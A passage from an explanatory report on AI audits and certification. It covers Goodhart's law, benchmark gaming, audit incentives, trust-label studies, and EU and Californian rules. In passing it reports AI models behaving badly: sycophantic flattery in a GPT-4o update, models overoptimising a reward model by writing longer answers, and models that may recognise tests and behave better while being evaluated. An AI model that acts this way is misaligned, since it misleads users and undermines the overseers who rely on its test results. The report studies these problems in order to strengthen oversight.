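OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published principles discouraged it and its researchers were already studying related problems. A tester could have measured at least part of the fault by showing the model the same poor business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and comparing the praise. No test that simple would show whether months of such conversations had made someone more isolated or led them to a bad decision.

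After the release, OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days before deciding that the model was not behaving as intended. Its detailed account gives no sycophancy score for the update or the version that replaced it, so readers cannot tell from it how large the change was. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release on testers' judgement even when the scores are good. OpenAI had just done the opposite, so this is a substantial concession, but it needs some limit because experienced testers will find something slightly odd in almost any new model. OpenAI could require them to describe what bothers them and then build a test for it.

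### What can four cases establish?

The table compares the cases by what people measured and what they learned later:

| Case | What people measured | Result | What remained | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender classification | Errors by gender and skin type | Very high for darker-skinned women | Whether software should guess gender | Outside researchers built a balanced test |
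| Police searches | False matches by group | Far more for Black women | Officers' checks, and when to use the software | A government test, journalists and inspectors |
| Amsterdam welfare | Wrongful flags by nationality, before the pilot | Almost equal after reweighting | New biases, and the objection to profiling | The pilot, journalists and welfare recipients |
| GPT-4o update | Skills, misuse and users' approval | Generally good | Sycophancy | Testers' unease, then wider use |

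These cases are well known because someone found a problem and was able to publish it, so they aren't a random sample of AI systems. Journalists rarely cover systems that pass their tests and then work well, so famous failures can make measurement look less reliable than it is. But the cases also leave out harms that nobody noticed, and they are unusually well documented. Amsterdam even ran Lighthouse's tests on its own data, which privacy law prevented it from sharing. Companies and governments that disclose less may have worse problems or fewer.

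The cases can show how a good score and a harm can occur together, but not how often they do. They also cannot show how often certificates fail, because the laboratory tested the police software without certifying it, and Amsterdam and OpenAI decided for themselves whether their systems were ready. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to choose certified systems at random, follow each in use for the same period, and look for the same kinds of harm in all of them, including those with no complaints.

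## What changes once a certificate depends on the score?

OpenAI used users' ratings both to train an update to GPT-4o and to help decide whether to release it, which made the ratings weaker evidence of quality. Certification can create the same problem for any score. Once a company needs a certain score to sell its product, it has a reason to raise the score by any means the rules allow, even if the product stays the same. The company can also use the certificate as an advertisement or as a defence against critics.

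### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The saying covers several processes, which do different amounts of damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, lists four that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

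Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy and a goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that drafts on height alone will get tall players who are not always good. A buyer who picks the highest-scoring of many hiring tools will tend to pick one that was partly lucky. Suppose each score is a tool's real quality plus a random error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A tool that scores 20 points above average will typically be 10 points better than average. The highest-scoring tool is still the best choice available, and a buyer who knows how large the errors are can correct for them.

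Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a score beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. A language model that declines a few loaded questions may well be less biased than one that answers them all. But if a test counts refusals as unbiased, a model can get a perfect score by refusing every question.

In causal Goodhart, the score and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a program that rates a language model's answers during training. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the program may learn to reward length, and the model will then write longer answers that are no better. A certifier could make the same mistake with paperwork. If careful companies tend to keep thick safety files, requiring thick files from everyone will increase the paperwork without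 making companies more careful.

Adversarial Goodhart is deliberate manipulation of the measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes how English hospitals responded to waiting-time targets for emergency departments in the 2000s. Some cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency department, made patients queue in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Some patients may have misjudged the time, so the gap doesn't measure the manipulation exactly, and the figures don't show how long patients would have waited without a target.

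The same paper describes two habits of Soviet factories that could easily carry over to bias audits. Managers avoided beating a target by much because they expected that doing so would raise the next year's target. Output also clustered around the target. A vendor whose impact ratio is 0.78 has a strong reason to raise it to 0.81, but little reason to raise it to 0.95. A regulator with enough audits could look for this by checking whether unusually many ratios fall just above the 0.8 threshold.

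### When a higher pass mark makes things worse

Optimising a proxy does not always end badly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple case in which a measure $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi$$

The outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. If errors are normally distributed, very large ones are rare and Goodhart's law is weak. If extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, the law is strong, and the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that further optimisation eventually becomes useless in the weak case and actively harmful in the strong one.

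To see how this could affect a certificate, suppose there are 1,000 tools on the market. For 990 of them, the test score equals real quality, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 90. The other ten score 99 because their developers trained them on the test questions, but their real quality is 30.

| Pass mark | Tools that pass | Average real quality of those tools |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 340 | 74 |
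| 80 | 120 | 80 |
| 89 | 21 | 61 |
| 95 | 10 | 30 |

Raising the pass mark from 60 to 80 works as intended, but raising it further removes the good tools and keeps the bad ones. A regulator who saw certified tools failing might raise the pass mark, which in this market would make the certificate worse than useless. The average error over all 1,000 tools is less than one point, so a validation study that reported only the average would miss this problem. To choose a safe pass mark, the regulator would have to examine the highest scorers separately, using a previously unseen test.

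### Improving the metric without reducing the harm

In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) work out the mathematics of one kind of manipulation and a way to block it. They consider an online platform whose recommendations an auditor checks for harmful content. Rules in Britain and the European Union increasingly treat such measurements as evidence of compliance. The platform chooses how each item appears, including its thumbnail and caption, and which of several equivalent posts to show. An automatic detector might give "I hate women" a high harm score and "I absolutely loathe women" a low one, although both express the same hatred.

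Let $x_v$ be the share of recommendations that go to version $v$ of some content. The detector gives that version a score $m(v)$ between 0 and 1, and $h(v)$ is 1 if the content is harmful and 0 if it is not. The audit score $M$ and the true share of harmful recommendations $H$ are

$$M(x) = \sum_v x_v\, m(v), \qquad H(x) = \sum_v x_v\, h(v)$$

The platform passes if $M$ is at or below a limit, such as 0.20. If two versions of the same harmful content have different scores, the platform can replace the high-scoring version with the low-scoring one. $M$ then falls while $H$ stays the same, so a lower $M$ is no longer evidence of less harm.

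What the auditor needs is a guarantee of the form

$$H(x) \le \gamma M(x) + \beta$$

which must hold for every mixture of content the platform could choose. Here $\gamma$ converts the audit score into harm, and $\beta$ is an allowance for mistakes. With $\gamma = 1.1$, $\beta = 0.02$ and an audit score of 0.20, at most 24% of recommendations could be harmful. The guarantee gives a ceiling, and the true figure may be much lower. It is also worth only as much as its two constants. Any metric satisfies the inequality if $\beta$ is 1, since harmful content can never exceed 100% of recommendations. Burnat and Davidson therefore want the auditor to publish the basis for the constants before the platform makes its choice.

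Their repair, the "semantic envelope", puts all versions with the same meaning into one group and gives each of them the highest score in the group. Their smallest example has one harmless item and one harmful item in two versions:

| Content | Harmful? | Detector's score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless item | No | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Harmful item, original version | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
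| Harmful item, altered version | Yes | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With the detector's scores, the platform could recommend only the altered harmful version and get an audit score of 0.10, under the limit of 0.20, even though every recommendation would be harmful. With the repaired scores, a harmful share of $s$ gives an audit score of $0.9s + 0.1(1-s)$. This is within the limit only if $s$ is 12.5% or less, and rewording no longer helps the platform pass.

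The general guarantee follows from the same arithmetic. If $\alpha$ is the lowest repaired score of any harmful group, every harmful recommendation contributes at least $\alpha$ to the audit score, so

$$H(x) \le \frac{M(x)}{\alpha}$$

In the example, this gives a ceiling of 0.20/0.90, or 22%. The actual maximum is lower, at 12.5%, because the harmless item also uses part of the limit.

Burnat and Davidson also calculated what a platform would recommend to maximize engagement while still passing the audit. In an invented catalogue of ten items, all of its recommendations were harmful when the audit used the original metric, and 7.4% were when it used the repaired one. The repair also reduced engagement by 18%, so a platform might prefer the weaker metric. Across 500 randomly generated catalogues, the harmful share averaged 100% before the repair and 11.6% after it.

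An auditor could instead give each version the average score of its group. This would also make rewording pointless, but in the ten-item catalogue it let through about twice as much harm, 14.6%. If the platform can add versions to a group, it can also bring the average down by adding low-scoring ones. Using the highest score, however, means that if the detector wrongly flags one wording of a harmless news report, every version of the report gets the high score.

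The guarantee fails if the detector misses every version of some harmful content. If the highest score in that group is 0.05, the ceiling becomes 0.20/0.05, or 400%, which rules nothing out. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting these groups separately as uncertified. Human reviewers' mistakes are also a danger. Reviewers who wrongly label ten of 1,000 posts as harmless are 99% accurate, but a platform could choose to show only those ten. High average accuracy therefore can't justify a small $\beta$.

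All the scores and engagement figures are invented, so they show that a platform could cheat such an audit but are not evidence that any platform has. Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, already describes gaming of recommendation systems as a major risk, but it means gaming by users. The model also doesn't cover lobbying by a platform over which versions count as equivalent.

### Choosing the test and learning the answers

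A company can sometimes improve its result by choosing the test. More than 70 fairness measures are available, so an assessor who tries several and reports the best one will often find something favourable. Suppose a biased tool has a 20% chance of passing any one measure. If an assessor could try ten unrelated measures, the chance of at least one pass would be $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Real fairness measures overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but trying more measures would still raise it. An assessor can also improve the result by choosing the data, as New York's audits with randomly generated scores showed. Naming the measure and the data before seeing any results removes much of this freedom.

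A developer can also train a model on the test, even unintentionally, because language models learn from internet text, which can include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark's questions and can solve 60% of the rest. It will score $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6$, or 72%, but a customer with similar new questions can expect it to solve only about 60% of them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues more generally that once developers optimise for a benchmark, its score increasingly measures the optimisation.

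Safety scores can be misleading even when no answers have leaked. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 studies of problems with benchmarks. It cites evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capabilities, so a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one. Critics call this "safetywashing". The review, by researchers at the European Commission, mainly covers papers that set out to criticise benchmarks, so it is a good guide to what can go wrong but not to how often.

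Developers usually replace a compromised benchmark with a new one that has harder or secret questions. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that replacing benchmarks is necessary but will never be enough. Their "measurement trap" is another name for Goodhart's law, and they think AI oversight is vulnerable to it because the same competitive pressures shape both the tests and the products. Developers organise their work around the published tests, so each new test starts to lose its value as a measure once its results matter to them.

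Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected when a car was being tested for emissions and changed how it ran during the test. AI models can now also recognise some tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

The essay overstates how automatic the process is. Testing a model doesn't ordinarily change it, though the essay describes models as adapting while evaluators are still testing them. Test results affect the released model only if developers use them in training or in choosing which version to release. Developers could keep some tests out of that process, and an outside certifier could keep its questions from them. The claim that every metric must decay also goes further than the mathematics, in which the damage depends on the size and frequency of the errors.

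The essay is more convincing when it argues that results from real use are missing. It cites a March 2026 report by NIST, the US standards agency, which found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it. Without those results, nobody can tell whether a good test score still predicts how a system will perform in practice. Gasser and colleagues suggest watching for signs that a benchmark is becoming less useful, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum or keep rising while results in practice do not.

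### What a certificate does for its holder

A certificate can be valuable to a company for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In the 1990s, the accounting scholar Michael Power described an "audit society", in which organisations increasingly arrange their work so that auditors can check it. Auditors then examine an organisation's records of how it controls itself, and may never look closely at the work. Power's argument is historical, and no single experiment can test it. The same concern applies to audits of AI management systems, because a company can do well in them by keeping good records of its risk reviews. To find out whether those reviews make products safer, someone would have to compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones.

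A company is audit-washing when it uses an audit to appear accountable without reducing the harm at issue. Even an accurate audit can be used this way. Suppose an auditor correctly reports that a hiring tool selects women and men at equal rates, and the vendor cites that report in response to a complaint about disability. The report has nothing to do with the complaint. Outsiders can look for audit-washing by comparing a company's public claims with what the auditor examined, and by asking what the company changed after the audit.

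Courts may also give such records too much weight. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that American judges had come to treat employers' compliance structures, such as anti-discrimination policies and complaints procedures, as signs of compliance without always asking whether they worked. Judges could in principle treat bias audits the same way. An ICLR Blogposts essay on audits as theatre lists legal protection first among an audit's benefits to a company, but gives no case in which a court accepted that defence. Audits can also help rejected applicants. Under New York's rules, an employer with a low impact ratio has to publish it, and a rejected applicant could take that figure to a lawyer. Both legal effects are plausible, but they remain predictions.

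Ragnedda and Ruiu describe a subtler process they call "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what a system should predict. Developers turn that choice into a technical target, auditors check the system against the target, and the choice is then presented to the public with the authority of an audit. This can happen without anyone intending it. The health-care algorithm ranked patients by expected costs, and an audit of those cost predictions alone would have made the choice to treat spending as a measure of need look scientific.

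The case shows that bias laundering could happen, but not that it did, because the researchers who audited the algorithm questioned the target and exposed the problem. Preventing bias laundering depends largely on whether the auditor may examine the target. Ragnedda and Ruiu write that without such scrutiny, compliance can "certify inequality".

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

Most auditors earn their fees from the companies they examine. A company that expects a bad result can choose another auditor, so auditors known to be strict may lose work. ICLR Blogposts argues that this leads auditors to favour metrics their clients can pass. Ragnedda and Ruiu add that a provider should not be able to define the benchmark, select the evidence and decide what counts as success without outside scrutiny.

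Even moderate leniency can make a certificate much less informative. Suppose half of all hiring tools are biased. A strict auditor passes 90% of the fair tools and 20% of the biased ones, so a tool it certifies has an 82% chance of being fair. A lenient auditor passes 95% of the fair tools and 60% of the biased ones, which lowers the chance to 61%. If an auditor passes every tool, the chance is 50%, the same as before the audit. A reader who sees only the certificate cannot tell these auditors apart, so it would help to know what share of tools each auditor fails.

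The incentive is real, but claims about its effect on AI audits rest mostly on argument. In New York, researchers found an auditor that had not failed a tool in any published audit. The auditor may be lenient, or its clients may publish only good results. A regulator could test these explanations by assigning some auditors to companies at random and comparing their verdicts with those of auditors the companies chose.

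Auditors can still do honest work when the client pays them. The terms of the pymetrics audit protected the auditors from pressure over the result, although the company still had a say in which questions they asked.

### Do labels raise trust?

Researchers have directly tested one part of this argument, the claim that certificates make people trust AI more, and their results conflict. If certificates had no such effect, companies would have less reason to distort them.

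Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 people in Switzerland to imagine AI systems in everyday situations and rate their trust from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced a real label for digital services and asked them to rate their trust again as if the AI had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 where the stakes were high, as in medical diagnosis or hiring, and from 67 to 73 where they were low, as in music recommendations. But people who learn about a label between two identical questions may guess what answer the researchers expect, and there was no comparison group without the label to show how much this affected the ratings.

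de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by assigning people to groups at random. In the largest of their three experiments, with 846 people, mostly in the UK, some participants read about an AI system with a certification label and others about the same system without one. The first group rated its competence at 5.06 on average on a seven-point scale, and the second group at 4.27. The label worked about equally well for high and low stakes. In an earlier experiment, a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one. The researchers had told the comparison group outright that its system had no label, so the difference may combine a reward for having one with a penalty for lacking one.

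*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that trust seals generally made no difference, although trust rose among people who trusted the organisation behind the seal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) also found no significant effect. It asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it a financial adviser should invest. Each person had one of four advisers: a human, an AI with no quality assurance, an AI with a certificate from TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, or an AI with a mathematical proof that it followed clients' preferences.

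| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences between the three AI advisers are small enough to be due to chance, though the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But people felt they understood the verified adviser better than the one with no assurance, and if that feeling is mistaken, it could do harm.

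The text that accompanied each certificate may help to explain the conflict. Participants who read about the certified financial adviser also read that its certificate did not ensure that it worked correctly. The hiring system's label came with a more reassuring text, which said that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Stating a certificate's limits honestly may make it much less persuasive, which would benefit readers even though it would hurt sales. Researchers could test this by showing people the same certificate with and without the caveat. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports another explanation, that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little for those that people already trust or distrust strongly.

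The three experiments with imaginary systems have a more basic limit. Scharowski and colleagues, Tausch and colleagues, and de Almeida and colleagues all measured how much people trusted a system, but none compared labels on good systems with labels on bad ones. Their experiments can therefore show whether a label raises trust, but not whether it helps people choose well. A label that raises trust equally in a fair hiring tool and a biased one does not protect applicants any better.

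Interviews suggest that people may misunderstand fairness labels in particular. Before their survey, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the label's four criteria. Eleven found that "security" covered what they had expected, but only two found this for "fair user interaction". Some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". They also wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies seeking the label.

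Labels can also make unlabelled systems seem less competent. In the largest experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, people who had also seen a labelled system rated the competence of an unlabelled one at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen no labels. The drop is small, but once a few vendors in a market had certificates, it would put pressure on all the others. A small firm with a good product and no money for an audit would lose customers. Other firms would have more reason to raise the underlying score in whatever way got them certified most cheaply.

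### Theatre or constraint

ICLR Blogposts draws the most sweeping conclusion from these incentives, arguing that audits deliver "legitimacy without justice" and can even prevent accountability. A regulator who sees an audit report may decide not to investigate further, and people who have complained for years may be too exhausted to continue. The essay argues that better metrics or stricter audits would not be enough, and that affected communities should have a share of the power to decide.

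The essay supports this with stories rather than systematic evidence, and at least one of them is unreliable. It describes the health-care algorithm as predicting the risk of death to find patients for palliative care, but the algorithm Obermeyer and his colleagues studied predicted costs, and health systems used it to offer extra help to patients with complex needs. The mechanism is still plausible, but the essay's examples don't prove that audits generally work this way.

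But public audits have sometimes invited more scrutiny, even when the audits were poor. In New York, the State Comptroller's staff and academic researchers used the published reports to find potential violations and gaps in the data.

The historian Theodore Porter has defended numbers along these lines. He argues that officials often turn to quantification because outsiders don't trust their judgement. A published rule of calculation leaves officials less room for favouritism, and strangers can check whether they followed it. An applicant who suspects an employer of prejudice, for example, can dispute its selection rates for each group more easily than an assurance that its managers are fair-minded.

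This defence is compatible with Goodhart's law, because the fixed rule that restrains an official also gives a company a fixed target. Outsiders need enough information to notice when someone is aiming at the target instead of the goal. An impact ratio of 0.83 on its own tells them very little. If they also had the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown and the cut-off score the employer used, they could recalculate the ratio and test how easily it changes.

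Even an incomplete disclosure sometimes reveals what was withheld. The Home Office and police chiefs had refused to reveal which threshold British police were using for facial recognition searches, but published test results let outsiders work it out roughly.

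## What do European and Californian rules ask certifiers to examine?

The law partly determines what outsiders can learn from a certificate, because it sets what certifiers must examine. New York's law requires one kind of number for one kind of software. The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers many more uses, and some of its duties require judgement as well as measurement. Two Californian laws signed on September 9, 2026 deal mainly with the auditors themselves.

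### Measurement and judgement in the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists high-risk systems such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who can get a loan. Most of the requirements apply to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, and some to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

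| Duty | Who has it | What someone could measure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine data for bias | Provider | Differences between groups | Which groups and differences matter |
| Declare accuracy | Provider | Error rates on a stated test | Which errors matter, and how many are acceptable |
| Ensure robustness | Provider | Performance on disturbed inputs | Which disturbances to expect |
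| Manage risks | Provider | Test results against limits set in advance | Whether the remaining risk to health, safety and rights is acceptable |
| Enable human oversight | Provider and deployer | How often staff overrule the system | Whether staff understand it and are free to disagree |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | Some deployers | How many people the system affects | How it could harm them, and whether the safeguards are good enough |

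The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a metric or a minimum score. The provider must state the system's accuracy level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The provider of a CV sorter could declare that the tool agrees with recruiters 92% of the time. An employer could check that figure, but it would not show whether the people the tool rejects could have done the job. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to inform the requirements on accuracy and robustness. If they do, a badly designed benchmark could help a system reach the market.

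The duty to examine data covers bias that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Checking for such bias often requires data on ethnicity, religion or health, which European data-protection law restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets providers use this data to find and correct bias if no other data would do. Deployers may now do the same, as may providers of systems that are not high-risk, but the amendment states that this permission does not oblige them to look for bias.

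A company that relies on this permission may not share the data with anyone else, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect applicants' privacy but make outside checks harder. The company could not do as pymetrics did and give applicants' ethnicity to university researchers, and an auditor who came later might find the data already deleted.

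Human oversight is harder to reduce to a number. The people in charge of a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and overrule or stop it. A caseworker might accept 99% of a system's recommendations because they are excellent, or because the caseworker has two minutes per case and a manager who dislikes delays. An assessor would have to watch the work and talk to staff to find out which.

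### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do and who will supervise it. They must also explain what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

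These questions cover much of what the bias audits in New York left out. A welfare office that answered them honestly would have to consider people who cannot get an explanation or reach a human, even if its error rates were perfect. But a private employer that uses a hiring tool generally doesn't have to answer them, even though hiring is a high-risk use.

The Commission's AI Office must produce a questionnaire to simplify the assessment. Under the 2026 amendment, deployers can also refer to, or copy from, the assessment that data-protection law may already require of them. This avoids duplicate work, but an assessment written about personal data may contain little about, for example, a fair hearing. The usefulness of the assessment will depend heavily on whether deployers have to write explanations or mainly tick boxes in the questionnaire.

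A provider assesses its system before selling it, often without knowing which offices will use it or how many staff will check its output. A deployer therefore cannot treat the provider's paperwork as proof that its own use respects people's rights.

### When the rules take effect

The requirements for most high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. The amendment postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The date is now December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems with a listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

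The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that a delay leaves those demands in place. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could also object to the delay, because people affected by these systems must wait 16 more months for its protection.

If a provider lawfully puts even one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool for private employers that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years. Buyers comparing tools in 2028 would need to ask when each one was launched, because an older tool may legally lack the European mark of approval.

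### The route to the CE mark

That mark is the CE mark, also used on toys and electrical goods, with which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU law. The provider of an AI system first judges for itself whether the requirements apply. A system with a listed use can be exempt from most of them if it does not pose a significant risk of harm. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasons and enter the system in an EU database, though the amendment reduced the information required in the entry.

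If the requirements apply, the provider sets up a quality management system, tests the AI system and compiles technical documentation. Next comes the conformity assessment, after which the provider signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the mark. Who carries out the assessment depends on the kind of system:

| Kind of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, including hiring, education, credit and welfare | The provider |
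| Biometric uses, including emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the law on that product specifies, often an outside body |

National authorities designate the outside bodies, which are called notified bodies. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by one. The CE mark on a hiring tool will therefore rest on what ISO calls a declaration rather than a certification, and no one independent of the vendor has to examine the tool.

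Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and regulators can fine a provider or take its system off the market if they later find that the assessment was wrong. But someone has to notice the problem first, and a rejected applicant in Paris will be no more able than one in Brooklyn to tell that a tool is biased.

### Harmonised standards

The AI Act leaves providers to work out what level of accuracy is "appropriate" and how thoroughly to look for bias. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in such details. Companies don't have to use them, but if a system meets a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that it satisfies the requirements the standard covers. Under this "presumption of conformity", a regulator who disagrees has to show why.

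The standards are very late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 from two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. The organisations missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August. They published one standard in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

The published standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider should organise its work. Following it may well improve the resulting systems, but it does not specify what bias test or error rate would satisfy the Act. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points companies instead to a code of practice, which does not bring a presumption of conformity.

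### Can a technical standard settle a question of rights?

Suppose CEN and CENELEC wrote a fairness standard for the tool in the earlier example, which was equally reliable for groups A and B but wrongly flagged people in group A more than twice as often. The tool would pass a standard based on predictive value but fail one based on false positives. Both standards could be technically flawless, but choosing between them means deciding who should bear the tool's mistakes, and many people think legislators and courts should make that decision.

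Eriksson and colleagues support this objection, concluding that no benchmark is neutral because each one mixes technical decisions with value judgements. The presumption of conformity makes the problem more serious, because a harmonised standard would give the committee's choice of metric legal weight in every EU country, while a research group's choice binds nobody.

The standard-setters' best answer is that a standard doesn't have to make this choice. It could specify how many people a test needs, how to calculate the uncertainty, and which error rates to report, and leave the acceptable gap to the law. The amendment describes the standards modestly, as "technical solutions" that help providers meet their obligations. Without standards, each provider would pick its own metrics, probably in private, and regulators would struggle to compare the results. The presumption covers only the requirements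 that a standard addresses, so it does not replace a deployer's assessment of fundamental rights or stop a rejected applicant from suing for discrimination.

This answer works well for methods of measurement but less well for risk management, where somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk to people's rights is acceptable. A technical committee makes that decision if the standard sets the limit, but the company that wants to sell the system makes it if the standard only requires providers to set a limit and write it down. A standard could require providers to consult the people affected and publish their reasons, which would at least let others challenge the decision.

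The Act bans some uses of AI regardless of how well a system scores, including software that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. In most other settings emotion recognition is a high-risk use, so providers will have to show that their systems meet the Act's requirements.

### A trial run with emotion recognition

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (January 2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald tried out such an assessment on software from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. The European standards were not ready, so they used a detailed questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The questionnaire covers six aspects of trustworthiness, and they assessed two of them, reliability and fairness.

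The original developers had stopped maintaining the software, so the researchers rebuilt it to match its documented performance. The software classified each face as angry, afraid, calm or surprised. The documentation mainly reported accuracy, which was about 54% for the rebuilt version, compared with 25% for random guessing. The photographs had no labels for race, sex or age, so nobody could have tested for bias.

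Further tests showed that the software was barely choosing between the four answers. On average, it gave its chosen emotion a probability of only about 27%. The researchers also calculated the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln p_i$$

If all four emotions are equally likely, the entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.386, which is the maximum. The software's was 1.38.

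Autischer and colleagues conclude that the software was not dependable. That may be slightly harsh, because it was right 54% of the time with 27% confidence, so its confidence figures understated its accuracy. The mismatch may come from its training method, which did not teach it to produce realistic probabilities. But an operator who relied on the confidence figures would have been badly misled, and the accuracy score did not reveal this problem.

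The researchers then built a larger model, added photographs and labelled all of them by race, sex and age. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the assessment's 60% minimum, and average confidence rose to 79%. The researchers treat the higher confidence as an improvement, but if that average covers all the test photographs, the model is overconfident, because it is right only 68% of the time.

With the new labels, they could also compare groups:

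| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Women | 69.8% |
| Men | 66.2% |
| White people | nearly 70% |
| Asian people | 67% |
| Black people | 62% |
| People under 70 | over 68% in every age group |
| People aged 70 and over | 45.6% |

The researchers judged the gaps acceptable and concluded that the system met the criteria for fairness and reliability. They recorded the result for people over 70 as a known limitation, because they could not find more photographs of older people, who are not the installation's main audience. They added that for other uses the problem would have to be solved before certification. Their judgement is reasonable for an art exhibition, but a reader who saw only that the system had passed for fairness would not know about the gap. The people who judged the gap acceptable had also built the system.

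Neither the documentation nor the tests addressed whether a face reveals what someone feels. The accuracy score shows how often the software agrees with the labels on the photographs. Even if the score were 100%, the labels might be wrong about the people, since a frightened person can look calm. The researchers also did not have time to examine four aspects, including data protection and people's control over the system. The results don't account for visitors who don't want a machine to analyse their faces.

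The questionnaire was still useful because it led the researchers to notice the missing labels, and nobody would have known about the poor results for older people without those labels. The researchers also state that completing it does not amount to compliance with the Act. Emotion recognition counts as a biometric use, so until the harmonised standards are available, a company selling this software for a permitted use would need a notified body to assess it.

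### California's voluntary assessments

California, by contrast, has rules for auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. In July 2026, *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, noted that the state had never required independent audits of AI by law. The two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September do not require them either.

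The first, SB 813, lets a state agency designate auditors as "independent verification organizations" if they have proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing suitable metrics, according to the signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can apply and what they must show. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. Auditors may take payment from the company they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

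An earlier version of the bill, which the committee analysed in July, would have gone further by setting up a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems. The software industry group BSA welcomed amendments on August 24 that removed both the commission and the standards, though it still considered the bill premature. Without those standards, the state will judge whether an organisation is competent but will not set a pass mark for the systems. Two approved organisations could therefore use different metrics and reach opposite conclusions about the same hiring tool.

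Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, and on changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. It does not have to report how many systems it has assessed or how many failed, so buyers may struggle to tell strict organisations from lenient ones.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told CIO Dive that the law was a first step towards a system with more "required or expected audits". OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

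### Rules for auditors

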